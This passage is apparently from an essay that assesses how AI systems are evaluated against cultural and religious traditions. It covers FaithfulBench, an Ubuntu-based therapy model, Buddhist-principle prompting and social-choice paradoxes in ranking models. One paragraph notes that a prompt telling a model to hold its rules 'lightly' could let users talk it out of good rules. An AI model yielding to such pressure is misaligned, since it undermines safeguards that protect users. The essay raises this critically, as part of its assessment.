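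Someone who puts autonomy first would say that the second answer did exactly what the user asked. A Catholic could reply that a good friend in the faith wouldn't set that faith aside just because the user asked. The verdict on the same conversation therefore depends on the tradition, and the benchmark is built to give the Catholic verdict. Its scores are a useful measure of faithfulness to a tradition, but they can't show that the faithful advice was right.

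No human scored the advice. The two judges agreed closely (a correlation of 0.83) and ranked the models in nearly the same order, but one of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also among the models being tested. The judges also read the guide that the models were given in the third condition, so some of the improvement in that condition may come from the models having seen the marking standard in advance. Experts audited the material for only three of the eight traditions, reading a sample of ten dilemmas in each.

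A single standard for each tradition also leaves out disagreements within it. When the researchers compared the advice in the texts of seven Protestant traditions on 50 pastoral questions, they found that it differed substantially on 16% of them. They kept 36 questions on which all seven agreed. This made the scoring fair but removed the questions on which a Protestant might most need an adviser who knows her own church.

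### A therapy model based on Ubuntu

*An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the researchers adapted themselves for South Africans with anxiety or depression, whereas benchmarks test models built by others. The model offers cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The researchers think the standard therapy emphasises personal responsibility too much to suit people with communal values, and they note that many users drop out of digital versions.

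They adapted the model's training data both on the surface and at a deeper level. On the surface, they simplified the wording and planned for greetings such as "Sawubona", titles such as "Mama" and "Tata", and references to the Bible or to ancestors. At a deeper level, they reworked two of the therapy's techniques, behavioural activation (planning activities that improve mood) and cognitive restructuring (examining and replacing unhelpful thoughts), around communal well-being, spiritual grounding and people's connections with one another. They then fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing model further) on the adapted data.

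The deeper changes could affect what the model recommends. Suppose a woman who has lost her job says that she is worthless. An ordinary version of the model might ask what evidence she has and suggest a daily walk. A version based on Ubuntu might ask who depends on her and suggest cooking with a neighbour. The risk of the Ubuntu version is that if her relatives are the ones calling her worthless, sending her back to them could make her worse, so a good therapist would first find out how they treat her.

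Forane and colleagues tested the model on case studies they prepared with expert advice. They used UniEval, a program that rates generated text, to score its conversation. They also measured how reliably the model used the therapy's techniques and how well it fitted the culture and language. Clinical psychologists reviewed and supervised the work. The researchers report that the model held empathetic conversations that met both their therapeutic and cultural aims.

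No patients or other users tried the model in live conversation, so there is no evidence yet that it makes anyone less depressed, keeps people in treatment or brings them closer to their families. The cultural scores are also a little circular, since the researchers trained the model to follow their account of Ubuntu and then checked that it did. A fairer test would compare it with the same model trained on ordinary therapy material. If half the users of the ordinary version dropped out (an invented figure), a trial with about 170 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35% among users of the Ubuntu version. The trial should also measure depression, because people may keep using a pleasant program that isn't helping them.

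### Prompting a model with Buddhist principles

A cheaper method is to add instructions without changing the model. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful prompts. The model received each request alone, and again with instructions based on mindfulness, emptiness (the idea that nothing has a fixed essence), non-duality (the idea that self and others aren't ultimately separate), boundless care, or all four together. The average safety score was 59.4 without added instructions and 74.7 with all four principles. It was 71.6 with boundless care alone and 64.7 with emptiness alone, though the improvement with emptiness was not statistically significant.

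The improvement is large, but the "safety" score measured more than safety. Harmfulness made up only 20% of it. Depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together made up 40%, so a rise of 38 points out of 100 on those three would account for the whole gain even if the answers were no safer. For example, when a student asked for help with cheating, the plain model refused. With the instruction on boundless care, it also refused, but it sympathised with his stress and suggested ways to use the evening. The second answer is kinder and more useful, but the first was already safe. GPT-4o also judged the answers, and it may give higher scores to its own more reflective style.

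The experiment had no secular comparison either. The combined prompt told the model to be honest about uncertainty and careful about potential harms, advice that does not draw on Buddhism. To learn whether the Buddhist ideas helped, the researchers would have to compare this prompt with an equally long one that asked for care and reflection in ordinary words.

The emptiness prompt could do harm. It told the model to treat its rules as context-dependent guidelines and to hold its objectives "lightly". That may help a model that applies rules too rigidly, but a user might say the same thing to talk a model out of a good rule. FaithfulBench penalises models for giving way to that kind of pressure.

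The researchers also report much more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. This is less surprising given that the instructions had told the model that there is no fundamental separation between itself and others. A harder test would pair the model with a partner who keeps betraying it, because compassion for everyone affected might then require the model to stop cooperating.

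Unlike the work on the therapy model, these experiments had a baseline, because GPT-4o received the same requests with and without the instructions. Forane and colleagues went further by changing the model itself through extra training, and they had psychologists review it. But both teams judged their systems by the systems' written output.

### Relationships, or talk about relationships

None of these tests measures a relationship. Survey scores come from comparing answers, and the people asking for advice in FaithfulBench are scripted. Kadous and colleagues say they want to capture advice's "formative effect", meaning whether it leaves a person closer to the life prescribed by her tradition, but they score whether the advice looks likely to have that effect.

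A language model's responses can meet a tradition's standards even when using the model weakens the relationships that tradition values. Suppose a widow's robot tells her every evening that family is precious, and does it so well that she talks to it for the hour she used to spend on the phone to her sister. A judge reading the transcripts by Confucian or Ubuntu standards might give the robot top marks, even though her relationship with her sister is getting weaker. A less charming robot that suggested she ring her sister and then stopped talking might score lower for empathy but do more good.

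Tests of a model's text are still useful. If a model tells people to cut off their mothers after one quarrel, an assessor can discover that in an afternoon, before anyone acts on it. But Bean and colleagues' study of medical scenarios shows why relying on such tests is risky, since the models did far better alone than people did with the models' help. There is no reason to expect people to find advice about families any easier to use.

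Researchers could measure the relationship directly. They could randomly assign widows either a robot that uses the Ubuntu or Confucian instructions or the same robot without them, and count each widow's calls and visits over six months. They should also interview the sisters and children separately, because a widow who enjoys her robot may not notice that she has stopped calling them.

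## What to do when traditions give different verdicts

Suppose a company sells the same clinical tool to hospitals in thirty countries. The tool advises clinicians, sends treatment plans to patients' phones and answers patients' questions there. In one hospital, 85% of patients want to keep it because they can ask about embarrassing things in private. But 60% of the relatives who look after them want the hospital to drop it, because plans now change without anyone talking to the family. Patients' health is about the same as before, and the hospital has to decide whether to renew the contract. An evaluator who used the four principles of medical ethics would probably pass the tool. One who followed Metz would want changes first, and a Confucian who puts the family first might fail it.

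People often run three questions together here:

- Does moral truth vary with culture?
- Whose values should bind the tool in this hospital?
- Who has the authority to decide?

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines moral relativism as the view that whether a moral judgement is true depends on context, such as a society's culture or even a person's attitudes. On this view, two societies can disagree without either being mistaken. Universalists hold that at least some moral judgements are true everywhere.

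Neither universalism nor relativism settles whose values the tool should follow. A universalist can believe that it is always wrong to hide a diagnosis from a patient who wants to know, and still think that a foreign software company should not overrule a country's hospitals on the matter. Relativism doesn't imply tolerance either. If the company's home culture approves of spreading its values abroad, the company is right to spread them by that culture's standards. Relativists also lack a way to choose between conflicting moral systems, a common criticism that *Meta-ethics and AI* repeats. A hospital in Toronto may face that choice when it treats a patient who grew up in Lagos.

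Even if everyone agreed to apply local values, they could still disagree about who has the authority to speak for them, since the health ministry, the hospital's managers, religious leaders and the patients could all claim it. At the global level, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that regional perspectives should inform AI rules, and that the UN is a suitable source of rules only if it addresses the epistemic injustices AI causes in poorer countries. But a UN body is unlikely to rule on a single hospital's contract.

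### Applying local standards

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for local standards in *Societal and technological progress*. They reject the assumption that people who reasoned well for long enough would all agree on one ethics. In their view, societies hold together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep disagreements peaceful, even when people's values differ. They want communities to shape the norms of the AI they use, while the company that makes the underlying model keeps basic safety guardrails. They deny that this is relativism, because their aim is to prevent destructive conflict and researchers can study which institutions do that well.

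How well a tool fits the local culture also affects whether people accept it. Participants in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* stressed that developers must respect a region's culture and traditions. A Ghanaian expert interviewed by Oguine and colleagues complained that content moderators apply their own rules about nudity, although Ghanaian attitudes and laws are different.

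The main danger is that powerful people will decide what counts as local. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), Pak-Hang Wong warns that malignant actors can justify violating important values by deferring to the local culture, for example by saying that it doesn't value privacy or that it approves of state intervention. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* quotes someone who worked on the project as saying that the United Arab Emirates hopes the chatbot's political line will match the monarchy's. A monarchy's political line isn't a moral tradition, and a Muslim jurist might well reject it. Cao writes in the Hastings Law Journal that cultural exceptions to human rights are especially harmful to women.

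Leibo and colleagues would divide authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, so that no one group controls the norms. This makes abuse harder, but somebody must still decide when the regulator and the users disagree. The guardrails are a bigger difficulty, because Leibo and colleagues argue that even minimal ethical constraints reflect their designers' moral assumptions. If so, their own guardrails do too, and they must justify imposing them on communities that object.

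### Keeping to what everyone shares

Other writers look for principles that all traditions already accept. Coeckelbergh (2025) discusses the theologian Hans Küng, who proposed a minimal global ethics of human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. The American philosopher Michael Walzer wrote of a "minimal universal code". According to the Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), this code prohibits arbitrary killing, slavery and genocide, and governments accused of violating it seldom defend themselves on cultural grounds.

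Cultures may share more values than their customs suggest. *Glocalization of bioethics* retells an example from the philosopher James Rachels, in which one people ate their dead and another buried them. Both were showing respect for the dead and disagreed only about how to do it.

The same example shows why shared principles often can't decide a case. A hospital can't work out what to do with a body from "respect the dead", or what to do with the tool from "respect patients and their families". *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* criticizes people for using "dignity" as a slogan or as a stand-in for other arguments. Coeckelbergh notes that people have appealed to dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for older people.

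Longer lists of rights have a similar problem. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights can't replace ethics. The Declaration protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy, which supports the patients who like the tool. It also gives the family, as the fundamental unit of society, a right to protection, which the relatives could cite. According to the Carnegie Council article, disputes beyond the minimal code are often about which right comes first, and a list that everyone accepts won't settle that.

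A shared minimum can still rule out some requests. If a government asked the company for the names of patients from a persecuted minority, Walzer's code would probably be enough to justify refusing.

### Learning from any tradition

Metz draws on African values without looking for what traditions have in common. In his chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection, he says he isn't appealing to these values "for reasons of relativism". He expects many of them, stated abstractly, to appeal to moral philosophers around the world. On this approach, a hospital might adopt or reject an Ubuntu criterion depending on how strong it finds the argument for it, whether the hospital is in Stockholm or Durban.

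This avoids treating people as representatives of their culture. It also explains how outsiders can improve a standard. For example, Jecker and Chung ask WHO to recognise the value of relationships in its guidance for every country.

But people will judge which insights are good partly by the values they grew up with. Leibo and colleagues point out that communities also differ over what counts as a good argument. Some want repeatable tests, and others defer to sacred texts or elders. An institution in Geneva could sincerely consult every tradition and still keep only the ideas it already liked. Metz can reply that people do sometimes change their minds for good reasons, as many Americans did about slavery. That is a good reply about moral truth, but the hospital must decide before everyone has been persuaded.

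### Treating cultures as unfinished

Younas (2025) argues in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* that cultures change, forget and borrow, so none has a fixed set of values to apply or overrule. He thinks ethical ideas often emerge when cultures meet. For example, people from several traditions might work out a conception of fairness that draws on Confucian harmony, Indigenous reciprocity and Western theories of distribution. He rejects both relativism and the imposition of universal rules.

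If a culture is still changing, local elites have a weaker claim to say what it requires. A minister can't settle an argument by announcing the culture's position, and a daughter who disagrees with her father may be helping to change the culture.

Younas cites a database of over 100 AI ethics documents from around the world as evidence that cultures already create ethics together. Many of the documents name fairness, transparency and privacy. But drafters may have copied these principles, as Chinese academics' heavy use of European guidelines suggests, and the experts Oguine and colleagues interviewed gave the shared words different meanings.

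A more serious objection is that Younas doesn't explain how to reach a decision. He wants traditions to deliberate "on equal terms" but describes his framework as an orientation with no single method. The terms are rarely equal. For example, the company can stop selling the tool, but the patients can't easily change hospitals. Coeckelbergh thinks nationalism and war may make open dialogue between countries impossible. He suggests a more modest alternative, in which governments agree on a few AI rules because they would all be worse off without any rules, even if they never agree on the moral reasons.

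### Why a single score isn't neutral

A buyer might try to avoid these arguments by ranking the systems under each tradition and combining the rankings. Suppose three systems are ranked under three traditions as follows.

| Tradition | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

Two of the three traditions prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority ranking is therefore circular, although each tradition's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

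The buyer could hold two rounds of voting, but then whoever sets the order can make any of the three systems win. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A faces C first, C wins and then loses to B.

Such circles occur in real evaluations. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters ranking language models. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three measures. By trying different sets of three measures, they found circles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

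*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes Borda's method, which gives a system two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each last. If the traditions have equal weight, A, B and C tie. The table shows the results when one tradition has slightly more weight than the others.

| Weights for X, Y and Z | A | B | C | Winner |
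|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | B |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | C |

In each row, the system ranked first by the tradition with the extra weight wins, so people who disagreed about the systems will now disagree about the weights. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because somebody has to decide what counts as one tradition. If the buyer divides X into two schools that rank the systems the same way and gives each school a full vote, A wins.

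*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that points can also reject an option that would beat every other one in a head-to-head vote. Under a points system, adding a weak competitor can change the order of the leaders too. When Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on history questions by average place, Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. After they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 came fourth and Claude 3 Opus fifth.

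No cleverer formula removes the problem completely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each voter compares those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

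Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved a stronger version of Arrow's theorem. If a method meets the other conditions but is allowed to produce inconsistent results, some set of rankings will make it rank all the options in a circle, leaving no overall order.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real disagreements may be simpler. Suppose A sends results only to the patient, B lets her choose whether to include her family, and C sends them to the family first. A tradition that ranks C first would probably rank B above A, because B at least allows the family to be included. If Z changed its ranking to C, B, A, then B would beat each of the others by two votes to one. More generally, majority voting avoids circles if the options lie along one line and each voter ranks them lower the further they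 are from its favourite. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern across all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked. A buyer should look for it before holding a vote, but would still have to explain why each tradition gets one vote.

### Whether to keep the tool that families distrust

One practical approach is to set a minimum standard of individual rights and leave other matters to local criteria. *Glocalization of bioethics* describes an earlier proposal of this kind, under which research ethics committees in different countries could negotiate their values but not go below a minimum based on human rights. AI companies have started to do something similar. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) listed uses that the company would not allow anywhere, including persecution and mass surveillance. Local versions of ChatGPT could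 change the language or tone but not the facts, and had to tell users when something was left out for legal reasons. These rules seem to forbid slanting facts to suit a monarchy, but OpenAI wrote them and can change them.

The hospital would keep the tool but change how staff use it. The minimum standards would require staff to let each patient use the tool or refuse it without losing care, and to keep her results from relatives unless she agreed to share them. Local criteria could then require staff to offer every patient a family meeting when her plan changes.

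This minimum standard puts the patient's refusal above the family's wish to know, so it isn't neutral. Someone who thinks families should make medical decisions together will reject that ranking. The best defence is that a patient overruled by both her relatives and her hospital has no one else to appeal to, while relatives who don't get her results can still ask her for them.

The hospital could instead publish each result separately, in the spirit of Elmahjub's pluralist benchmarking. It would report that health was unchanged, that 85% of patients wanted the tool and 60% of relatives didn't, and that the tool met the four principles but not yet Metz's standard. Nobody could hide the families' distrust in an average of, say, 7 out of 10. However, the hospital would still have to decide whether to renew, and the company could advertise only the results it liked. Whoever decides should therefore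 have to publish their reasons, including why one result mattered more than another.

Deliberation might change the results. Staff could interview patients and relatives separately, then bring them together to look for an arrangement everyone can accept. They might learn that most relatives don't mind the private questions but are afraid of giving the wrong dose after a change they never heard about. The tool could then offer to send only medicine changes to a relative the patient names. The patient could accept this because she chose it, and her son because he could now do his duty. They wouldn't have to agree on whether autonomy or family comes first.

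If the meeting fails, the hospital needs a default. Dropping the tool unless everyone agrees gives the relatives a veto, while keeping it gives them little power to change the tool. A sensible default, based on the floor, would let patients who want the tool keep it and require the hospital to fix what it can of the families' complaints by a set date.

That default works only for patients who can decide for themselves. If the patient is a four-year-old, her parents have to give the medicine and are responsible for her interests, so their distrust should count for much more. If they still object after a proper explanation, the hospital should stop using the tool for her unless stopping would put her at serious risk.
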